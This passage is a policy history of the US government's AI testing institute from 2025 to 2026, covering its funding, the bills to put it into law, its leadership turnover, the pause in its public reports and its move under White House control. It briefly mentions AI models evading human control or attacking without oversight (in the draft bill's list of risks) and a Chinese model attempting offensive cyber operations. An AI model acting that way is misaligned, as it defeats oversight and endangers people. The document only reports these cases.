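Trump's staff then gave the institute much more to do, including some of what the old institute's supporters had meant by safety, now under other headings. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a national strategy published seven weeks after the renaming, names the institute in seventeen recommended actions, one of which appears twice. The institute was to lead the evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It was to help write security standards for data centers, advise on responses to AI incidents, and convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. It was also to work with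 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and on keeping AI systems under control.

Lutnick announced his decision before the plan came out, so the plan cannot have caused it. But officials were preparing the plan that spring, and his June statement contains several of the same assignments, so he probably knew that the White House would have uses for the institute. After July the plan also made the institute harder to close, because the administration would have had to find someone else to carry out much of its own strategy.

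The institute's supporters in Congress could claim some credit for the plan. In a January 2026 briefing, the House Science Committee, under its Republican majority, noted that the plan's proposals on AI evaluation matched both Lutnick's announcement and the House bill of 2024. OpenAI had also suggested using the institute as a front door to government. The White House may have taken these ideas from legislators and companies or reached them independently, since many people who thought about AI and national security in those years wanted the government to be able to test the most capable models.

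### Where supporters and officials wanted different things

Because supporters and officials agreed on so much, the most useful evidence comes from tasks that only one side wanted. Civil-liberties groups wanted the government to study discrimination, but the administration did not, and that work disappeared from the institute's mission. The administration's Action Plan also directed the institute to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points", although nobody had asked for this in the coalition letters of 2024 and neither bill mentioned it.

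In both cases, the institute's mission matched what the officials wanted. But they could prevail easily in the first case, because the civil-liberties groups had little influence with this administration and had left the coalition a year earlier. A fairer test would be a task that the large AI companies wanted and Lutnick opposed. No such task is apparent, so the companies never had to show how much of the institute's work they could protect.

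China may also have been a reason to keep the office. In the announcement that kept it, Lutnick included the task of assessing foreign models, which the institute's staff already had the skills to do. The institute later published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but this came after the renaming and so isn't evidence of his motives. A government that wanted to know how far ahead American models were had to test those too, so the work on Chinese models gave the older testing programme a justification that was easy to defend to Republicans. The two kinds of testing are hard to separate because the same group did both.

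### Cheap and without power

The institute was also small and had no regulatory powers, but that isn't enough to explain its survival. Lutnick's department scrapped expert advisory bodies early in 2025, although such bodies cost little and only give advice.

The lack of power probably mattered more than the low cost, because it gave industry groups little reason to ask Lutnick to close the institute. Ted Cruz expected voluntary work to lead to binding rules, and Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, similarly suggests that the institute's evaluations could prompt other agencies to regulate. In 2025 that danger was still remote. Low cost and weak powers made the institute safe to keep, but they didn't give anyone a positive reason to want it.

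### The alarm of 2026

By spring 2026 the administration itself had become more worried about what the newest models could do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for speed without guardrails. The May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and some form of pre-release clearance for new models.

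If concern about these models was now sustaining the institute, its work should have grown after the spring, and officials should have used it instead of building something new. Its testing did grow. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved Jay Obernolte's new bill to put the institute into law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that by October the institute had a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release.

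Officials' later alarm does not explain why the institute survived 2025. They kept it then for standards and competition with China, and it was partly luck that a year later they had a testing team for a problem they now took seriously. The new demand did not make the institute large or secure. Officials can want an office's work very much without caring whether the office stays independent or even survives. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still called the institute "tiny" in November 2026, and by then the White House was drawing the institute's senior staff closer to itself.

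The government's own demand for security testing is the explanation that best fits the evidence. That demand predated the decisions of 2025, continued through a change of president, and explains both the office's survival and the tasks it kept and gained. NIST's reputation and Lutnick's interest in standards help to explain why the work stayed where it was. The senators may have prevented serious damage in the weeks before anyone had settled the new mission. Carson is therefore partly right but gives the supporters too much credit for an outcome that the administration had its own reasons to want.

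### A document that companies use every day

In February 2026, industry groups defended NIST's AI Risk Management Framework much more firmly than they had ever defended the institute. The framework, which the March 2025 letter had praised, is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and deal with the risks of the AI systems they build or use. At the end of Trump's first term, Congress passed a law telling NIST to write it, and NIST published it in 2023. The Action Plan ordered NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, which means the order was partly misdirected.

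Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* reported that lobbyists feared a broad rewrite of the framework, which could upset the procedures businesses had spent time and money building around it. Deleting a few words would have caused companies little trouble. The lobbyists also thought that states might respond to a rewrite by writing their own versions, so that a company operating nationally would have to follow several.

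Ten trade associations, all named in BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), wrote to Lutnick on February 12. Four of them, BSA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet, had asked Congress in October 2024 to authorize the institute. Others represented carmakers, banks, cable companies, mobile networks and makers of consumer electronics, industries that had mostly stayed out of the institute's coalition. The American Bankers Association signed in support of the framework, although the large banks in the institute's consortium had not signed anything in support of the institute.

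The signers accepted that the department would make "targeted modifications" and described the framework as an ideal way to carry out the administration's priorities. But they named the framework explicitly and asked Lutnick to preserve its "core structure and functions", because companies had "invested heavily" in using it. The industry letter of March 2025 had been much vaguer.

This was only a joint letter, and the lobbyists expected a revision whatever they wrote, so it is better evidence of what the industry valued than of what it could save. Still, the difference in what they asked for is striking. The signers told Lutnick that the framework gave everyone involved a "common language", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). A bank that has arranged its internal reviews around those terms would notice a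 rewrite at once, much as a farmer notices the loss of a subsidy, and would have to pay people to redo the work.

The institute has few users of this kind. The AI developers come closest, since they can fix the weaknesses its testers find. But as of May 2026 only five had announced agreements with it, and they employ their own testers. Without it, they would lose a useful second opinion and a convenient contact in government, but they could still release models. Other federal agencies may come to depend on the institute for advice on evaluating AI, as the Action Plan intended. They could defend it inside the government, though they cannot lobby Congress as a trade association can.

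Companies that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might give the institute a broader group of users. The institute has asked for comments on how to deploy agents securely. Two banking groups have separately called for voluntary guides on the subject, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*. They want a bank to know which automated system is acting, what it has permission to do, and what records exist if something goes wrong. If the institute wrote such a guide and banks built their controls around it, the banks would have a reason to defend the office that kept it up to date. The institute had nothing comparable to offer them in 2024 and 2025.

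## Funding and new bills in 2026

In its budget for fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the institute's annual funding from $11 million to $27 million. By early December 2026, Congress had not approved the increase or enacted any of that year's four proposals to establish the institute in law. A House committee approved one of them without dissent in June but postponed the question of funding.

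### The budget since 2024

A fiscal year runs from October to September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.

| Fiscal year | Request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, since the institute did not exist at budget time | $10 million to establish the institute |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work | A full-year law that mostly repeated 2024 levels |
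| 2026 | About $757 million for NIST's main research account | $1.25 billion for the account, with up to $10 million of it for the institute |
| 2027 | $27 million for the institute | No final law by early December 2026 |

In their April 2024 letter, 88 organisations requested the increase for 2025. Congress never finished an ordinary budget for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* lists the law it passed instead as the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act. Such laws leave little room for anything new.

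Money may not have been the main constraint in 2025. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency had $51 million for AI that year but committed only $38.2 million, and that it planned to commit $70 million in 2026, about $14 million more than Congress provided for that year. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, of which the institute is a small part. The dismissals and a government-wide hiring freeze in fiscal 2025 would have made it hard to spend money on new staff.

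President Trump signed the 2026 law on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Federal Budget IQ calculated that NIST's research account grew by $392 million over 2025, to $492 million above the president's request. Earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular recipients, often in their home states, made up $405 million of the new total. Without them, NIST's research money fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

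For 2027 the administration proposed further cuts to NIST's research, with about a third less for quantum science and 35 percent less for biotechnology. The only increase in NIST's request was $16 million for the institute. Of this, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". NIST wanted 34 new posts, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. It promised to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, although ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

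The institute's supporters asked for more resources in 2026, and OpenAI was among the companies that wanted it to have more money. In a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the software trade association SIIA complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the American institute's staff and funding. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one, even though the British economy is roughly an eighth the size. Even at $27 million, the American institute would have only about a third of the British institute's budget.

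However, the $27 million request came from the administration, which had its own uses for security testing. The increase closely fits the White House's AI Action Plan, which NIST's submission cites as the reason for it, so it is hard to credit the coalition.

### What "up to $10 million" guarantees

Congress can fund the institute without establishing it in law because NIST already has legal authority to do research on AI. The appropriations law puts money into a few large NIST accounts. Negotiators from the two chambers then publish a joint explanatory statement, in which they tell agencies how to divide each account. The statement for 2026 allocates $10 million to the institute.

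According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the institute. The wording sets no minimum for the institute. A commerce secretary could have given it $1 million, spent the other $54 million elsewhere in NIST's AI programme, and still complied.

Even a minimum in such a statement gives limited protection. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned a federal treatment programme for disabled Native American children. The Indian Health Service had paid for it out of a general appropriation and had repeatedly told Congress about it, but no law required it. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review the agency's decision to close the programme. An agency may divide a lump sum as it sees fit unless the statute says otherwise, and instructions in committee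 documents are not legally binding. The institute is in much the same position as that programme.

Agencies usually follow these instructions anyway, because they need money from the same committees the next year. NIST also tells the appropriations subcommittees when it reorganises, as it did on April 8, 2026. A secretary who underfunded the institute would have had to explain it to Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate subcommittee and had defended NIST in 2025. This gives the institute some protection, though it depends on Moran caring enough to object.

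The weak wording has done no visible harm so far. NIST said the institute's existing base was $11 million, so the institute was evidently receiving about as much as Congress allowed. The department wanted to spend the money, and no one yet knows what would happen if it did not.

Congress has protected other NIST programmes more firmly. The administration's 2027 budget would have ended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers and has centres in every state. The House Republicans' bill kept it at $175 million, the same as in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Earmarks in NIST's accounts came to $663 million in 2026, more than sixty times the institute's maximum funding. Rourke's point about geography explains this well, since nearly every legislator has a manufacturer or university at home that would miss the money, whereas the institute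 might hire a few dozen people and test a handful of companies.

### What the four proposals would put into law

Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill, now S. 3952, on February 26. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the new version reflects Trump's Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding". The bill would authorize the institute under the name Lutnick gave it and have it develop voluntary standards, performance benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems.

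The two sponsors described the same bill slightly differently. Young's summary lists partnerships between government, business and academia, while the Senate Commerce Committee's version adds civil society. The committee's Democrats also left "NIST AI Safety Institute" in one of their headings. The ambiguity may have helped both sponsors, since Young needed Republican votes and Cantwell wanted to keep the old supporters, or the heading may just have been left over from 2024.

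In the House, Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) proposes a law close to the 2024 House bill. Jay Obernolte took part in the other two House proposals. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft covering much of AI policy. The other proposal, H.R. 9363, deals only with the institute. The House Science Committee worked from the text in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

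| | Lieu's bill | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | H.R. 9363, before the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Head | NIST's director or a designee | A director appointed by the commerce secretary | A qualified director appointed by the commerce secretary |
| Main work | Measuring reliability, security and safety | 27 duties, including licensing auditors of AI developers | Security testing, voluntary agreements and comparisons with foreign models |
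| Enforcement | No new powers | Refers violations to the attorney general | No powers |
| Money authorized | $10 million, for 2027 only | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 |
| Specially hired experts | NIST's existing 15 | No limit | 15 |
| Expiry | After six years | After three years | After five years |

Lieu's bill adopts the name Lutnick chose but little of the mission he set. It includes safety in nearly every list of purposes and gives civil society a place in a statutory consortium. Lutnick had confined testing to "demonstrable risks". The bill would require support for research on risks "across several timescales" and gives demonstrable risks as an example, so officials could not use the word "demonstrable" to exclude more distant dangers. It also keeps the 2024 rules on scientific integrity and anonymous complaints.

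H.R. 9363 is much closer to the 2025 mission. The text the committee took up does not contain the word "safety". The director would have to test security measures, assess models from the United States and its adversaries, and compare American progress with theirs. Voluntary testing agreements would cover threats to national and economic security. The bill adds nuclear and radiological weapons to the cyber, biological and chemical risks Lutnick named.

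Both House bills leave out the promise to resist foreign regulation of American technology, the most combative part of Lutnick's statement. H.R. 9363 would let the institute share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in adversary countries. The director would also have to seek advice from whichever small businesses, academics and non-profits the director considered appropriate. The bill would write the security work into law and restore a little of the cooperation that the 2025 mission had dropped.

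The bill leaves large gaps in the institute's protection. The director may publish evaluations but is not required to. The commerce secretary may study moving the institute out of NIST, the parent agency whose reputation had sheltered it. But the director would be entitled to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. That access, which none of the 2024 texts provided, would let the director defend the institute's work inside the government.

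Obernolte and Trahan's draft would change the institute far more. It contains much of the Action Plan, including work on international competition and on threats to data centers. It would also have the institute license independent auditors to check whether AI developers are managing catastrophic risks adequately. Those risks include attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases in which it evades human control. The draft would restore the work on model autonomy that Lutnick had dropped and add legal obligations for companies.

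Three of the four proposals use the name that Lutnick chose in 2025, and the fourth changes one word of it. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the institute again, so any of these bills would now require another name change. Young had waited for the administration's plan so that his bill could match it, but an administration not constrained by a statute can keep changing its plan.

### The vote of June 25

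The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 29 to 0. In 2024 both chambers' committees had approved their bills by voice vote, so this was the first roll-call vote to show how much support the institute had. Republicans who might have opposed a "safety institute" created under Biden were willing to publicly support a security center that Trump's officials used.

But almost everything passed easily that day. The House Science Committee's record lists ten bills, eight of which passed unanimously and two with one vote against. Some of that agreement was arranged in advance. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, told the committee that the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities, and she did not offer it. Members did disagree when recorded votes were forced on two Democratic amendments on AI education, both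 of which failed.

The committee accepted three substantive amendments to H.R. 9363 by voice vote, all from Democrats. Bill Foster added standards for AI agents, and Valerie Foushee added research on explaining how models reach their results. George Whitesides directed the institute to track trends in AI systems that do AI research. Foushee's and Whitesides's amendments moved the bill a little closer to what the safety groups had wanted from the original institute. Foushee withdrew a proposal for assessments of AI's risks to children.

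Obernolte withdrew two of his amendments, one of which would have raised the authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the institute's duties, according to Roll Call, but conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million. But he warned against authorizing the institute in a way that might "undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests that he expected a larger number to lose the bill votes later.

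The other amendment would have removed the limit of 15 on a special category of technical experts. The institute could still hire other staff, but the commerce secretary could hire these experts outside the normal process and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The best-paid scientists in NIST's 2027 budget request would have earned about $169,000, far less than leading AI companies offer. With 15 such posts, the institute could recruit a good small team but would struggle to test every important new model and also do the rest of what the bill required.

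The committee supported the institute unanimously, but the $20 million it approved was less than the $27 million that the administration had already requested for 2027, even as the administration tried to cut most of NIST's other research. Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount, but House rules let a member object when they do, unless the House waives the rule. A low authorization can therefore be used to argue for a low budget.

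The unanimous vote shows that support is broad and that the institute no longer has open opponents on that committee. It is weak evidence of how strongly members support the institute, because none of them had to give up anything. Babin and Obernolte may have been right to secure the statute first and argue about money later. If so, a larger institute would have had fewer supporters than a small one. This is consistent with Meier's finding from the 1970s that outside support did little to increase an agency's resources.

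Votes on actual spending were much closer. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that members voted 32 to 28 on May 13 to approve the bill that funds NIST. They disagreed over several departments, so the vote is not evidence of their views on the institute in particular. The bill gave NIST's research $725 million excluding earmarks, slightly less than the president had requested. That amount would cover the institute's increase only if Congress also cut other NIST research by about as much as he proposed.

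### Tying the institute to state laws

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would write the institute into federal law and preempt (override) many state AI laws, particularly those on how developers build their models. The institute would provide part of the federal oversight that replaced those state laws.

Under the draft, large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to report a serious safety incident to the institute within 15 days of discovering it, and could face fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could opt to receive the incident reports and help enforce the law. One clause bars governments from using what companies give the institute to regulate those companies, which would be hard to reconcile with another clause that has the institute refer audit findings for enforcement.

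AI developers have a much stronger reason to care about the institute's law when it is combined with preemption of state laws. A company that already has a testing agreement gains little from putting voluntary testing into statute. One national set of rules could save it from complying with many different state laws, and it might well spend money and call in political favours to get that. But it would be doing so for preemption, so if negotiators later weakened the institute and kept the preemption, many of these companies would still have what they wanted.

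Using the institute to justify overriding state AI laws also gives it new opponents, because members of Congress who had never objected to a testing office inside NIST would have good reason to vote against such a bill. In 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, two of the main sponsors of the institute's Senate bill, led the effort to remove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the institute's most persistent supporter, also opposed the moratorium.

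The safety groups would face the hardest choice. The draft would require audits, which the Center for AI Policy had wanted since 2025, and give the institute a budget several times larger than any the coalition had previously sought. But it would also preempt many state laws, including some that might become stronger than the federal one. Ted Cruz, the institute's leading critic in 2024, had championed the moratorium in the Senate, so he might now accept a statute for the institute in exchange for preemption.

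The draft would also remove some of what had made the institute acceptable. Companies had liked that it could not punish them, and the administration had found such an office easy to keep. An institute that licensed auditors and reported violations would be much closer to a regulator. Its funding would be more secure in one respect, because it could charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without waiting for Congress. But it would depend partly on the companies it oversaw, so Rourke's warning about agencies that depend on their clients would apply to it more directly.

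Obernolte moved H.R. 9363 separately, so Congress could still pass a statute for the institute without a fight over preemption. But members who want preemption have a reason to save the institute for the larger package, where its popularity might attract votes that preemption would not get by itself.

### Since the summer

No floor vote on H.R. 9363 is known to have taken place since the committee approved it. House leaders can bring up uncontroversial bills under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. A bill approved 29 to 0 in committee would be a natural candidate. In the Senate, a single senator's objection could still force the bill's supporters to find floor time.

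By mid-September, some House Democrats were calling on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Cantwell proposed her own AI framework in October. There were already many proposals by then, and each new one gave legislators another version to negotiate over.

The usual way to pass a stalled bill is to attach it to the annual defense bill, but this offers little help to a package built around preemption. House leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense bill in late 2025 and gave up after members of both parties objected. Provisions on the institute alone would be easier to attach, if the senior members of the committees responsible for it agreed.

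The 2027 appropriation was also late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) shows that Moran's bill was still a draft awaiting committee action on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The government was running on a stopgap law that was due to expire on December 11. Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's spending rate and do not pay for new projects, so the institute could not count on the extra $16 million or the 34 posts.

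Any of the four proposals that Congress has not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November. The Senate bill's two main authors, Young and Cantwell, and its best-known former opponent, Cruz, will probably all take part in the next attempt, since none of them was up for election in 2026. They can start from the text of H.R. 9363, which Republicans and Democrats in the House have already accepted except for the amount of money.

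## Leadership, publication and White House control in 2026

In 2026 the institute lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its evaluations, and the White House began to manage its senior staff more closely. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* summed up the situation: "CAISI isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined." Because no statute backed the institute, what independence it had came from NIST's custom of letting scientists measure things and publish the results.

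### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the institute. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being brought on board when the department picked someone else. A department official told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

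Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If that dispute was the reason, Burns lost the job because of a former employer, not because of anything the institute had found. The administration did not object to everyone from the AI companies, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July.

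Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When the institute announced its new testing agreements in May, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding the most advanced models, Axios reported.

Fall had little influence on the largest decision of his tenure. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models worldwide, as five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in an August letter. The department fully lifted the controls after 18 days. Transformer reported that the institute seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, but that its findings barely affected the outcome, which presidential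 advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

Fall resigned on July 20, about three months after taking the job. NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the institute, a department spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026). Raman, a scientist and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was still running both the institute and the rest of NIST in November.

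### The pause in public reports

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed the week before. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The institute would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

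That White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The National Security Agency's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. According to the *Journal*'s sources, some officials thought this gave work to a new group that the institute was already doing.

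The officials had a reasonable case for some secrecy. The *Journal* linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed account of how testers got a model to find a serious software flaw could help an attacker before anyone repaired it. But testers can publish a model's overall results and withhold the method, so this concern is a better reason to edit reports than to stop publishing them. The pause also outlasted the first months of the new order. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

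There was at least one exception, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that appeared on NIST's website in July. The institute and its British counterpart had tested the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, the same subject that had made officials nervous about publication. Officials may have been more willing to publicise the dangers of a Chinese model than of an American one, or they may have seen no point in withholding results that the British could publish anyway.

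The institute reportedly also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. This is harder to explain, because under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study exactly this and publish the results "as appropriate". Such findings would not help an attacker, and they would embarrass only the American companies' competitors. Perhaps the staff had dropped the work for lack of time, or officials applied the pause without much thought about which reports were sensitive.

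### What members of Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked about the missing reports in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office (Budd, 2026). The Associated Press put the start of Congress's questions later, in August. Budd argued that open findings help researchers and testing organisations outside government, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let the institute work alongside the National Security Agency and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

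*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a press release from Senator Ted Budd's office, makes the request sound firmer than it was. Cairncross could have met it by publishing almost nothing and saying that nothing more was possible.

The five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on August 3, mainly about the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked which agencies judged a model's risks, what role the institute played, and whether independent experts could help with testing, but they did not ask about the pause.

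The inquiry that did came ten days later from Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Khanna (2026) put four questions to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and asked for answers by September 1:

1. What were the specific justifications for reportedly ousting Burns and Fall, removing documentation of the testing agreements, and blocking the institute's reports?
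2. How would the department respond to the security problems that testers had found in Kimi K3, and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of such models while the institute had no permanent director?
4. Would the institute test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The letter's second paragraph says Fall "resigned", but its first question says Fall was "ousted". The removed documentation was a section of the department's website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer says the section disappeared in May without explanation.

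It is unclear whether Lutnick ever replied. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute that the Associated Press sent in November. Khanna belonged to the House minority and could not issue a subpoena alone. He had also written to Lutnick, although press reports said the White House had made the decision to stop publication. Budd had written to the appropriate officials.

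Both men relied heavily on competition with China, which was probably the argument most likely to persuade the administration. But it did not fully defend open research, because officials could have accepted it completely and resumed reports on Chinese models while keeping every finding about American ones private.

### The second renaming

On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The White House argued that the older term no longer described what the technology could do. Trump also called anyone who still used it "the enemy", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

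The order changed little besides vocabulary. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it applies to websites, letters, reports and other documents whose wording is not set by statute, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose changes to the law. For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a spam filter. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

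NIST complied by the next afternoon, updating its main web page on the subject. The page is now titled NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) and still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By October 12 Reuters was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2025 Lutnick had announced a new mission along with the new name. This time the name followed from a government-wide rule, and no comparable list of new duties seems to have come with it.

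The order applied only to non-statutory documents, so a name written into law would have been safe. Ted Lieu, who wrote one of the House bills on the institute, predicted in December that Congress would not adopt the new term except for models close to real superintelligence. The renaming did not interrupt any tests or suppress any results, so companies and safety groups had little reason to quarrel with the president over it.

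### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

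On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Neither account is official, and they may describe different stages of the same plan. But they draw on different kinds of source, some inside the administration and some outside it, and both describe control moving to the White House.

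Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which organised the first coalition letter in 2024, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But if The Information's account is right, the staff now answer to one of the officials who stopped their reports, so the fear that findings will be withheld has some basis.

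Others expect the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money. The first expectation is reasonable. The institute's tests counted for little in June, when people close to the president were deciding what to do about Anthropic's models, so working alongside those people is unlikely to reduce its staff's influence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* shows that Kratsios has supported the institute's case for more money, but Congress would still have to provide it.

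Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still be useful to the public. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. Yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic release with new models have included vulnerabilities that the institute found. An institute's usefulness to the public depends largely on whether the officials who gain control of it want the public to see its results.

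### Testing in private and testing in public

A developer gets most of the benefit of government testing even if the results aren't published. It can fix the weaknesses the testers find, and it gains a working relationship with officials who might otherwise make trouble for it. Security agencies can also learn what they need from a confidential report. But voters, independent researchers and businesses choosing between AI products get nothing unless someone publishes the results.

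Developers have some interest in publication. A good result from a government laboratory is useful advertising, and a bad result for a Chinese competitor may help developers even more. NIST's rankings of facial recognition software have not damaged its relations with industry, so companies evidently tolerate public comparisons, at least where buyers expect them.

A company wants to publish good results much more than bad ones, and it cannot know in advance which it will get. A poor result could put off customers or give a regulator a reason to act. Publishing is even harder for a trade association, because any ranking that pleases one member will annoy another. Companies avoid much of this problem when they release findings in their own documents. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable included findings from the British institute and none from the American one,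 according to Transformer, but the companies decided how to present the British results.

The restrictions on Anthropic's models gave developers a stronger reason to want to know what sort of finding could take a product off the market and how to dispute one. The government had acted on an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. The five senators asked for public standards and a process for rebuttal. But the government could publish its standards and still keep every test result secret, so a company could get this protection without defending the institute's reports.

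The companies' conduct in 2026 fits the view that they were interested mainly in the testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements less than two weeks after the news that the department had dropped Burns. OpenAI called for a stronger institute about a week before the *Journal* reported the pause, so it was not responding to the pause. Accounts of the pause mention no protest from a developer. Companies may have complained privately, and Anthropic, already in a dispute with the administration, was badly placed to lead a public campaign. The companies also needed the institute less as a source of standards by October, when the White House was considering another option. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might let industry leaders set up their own body for safety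 and security standards.

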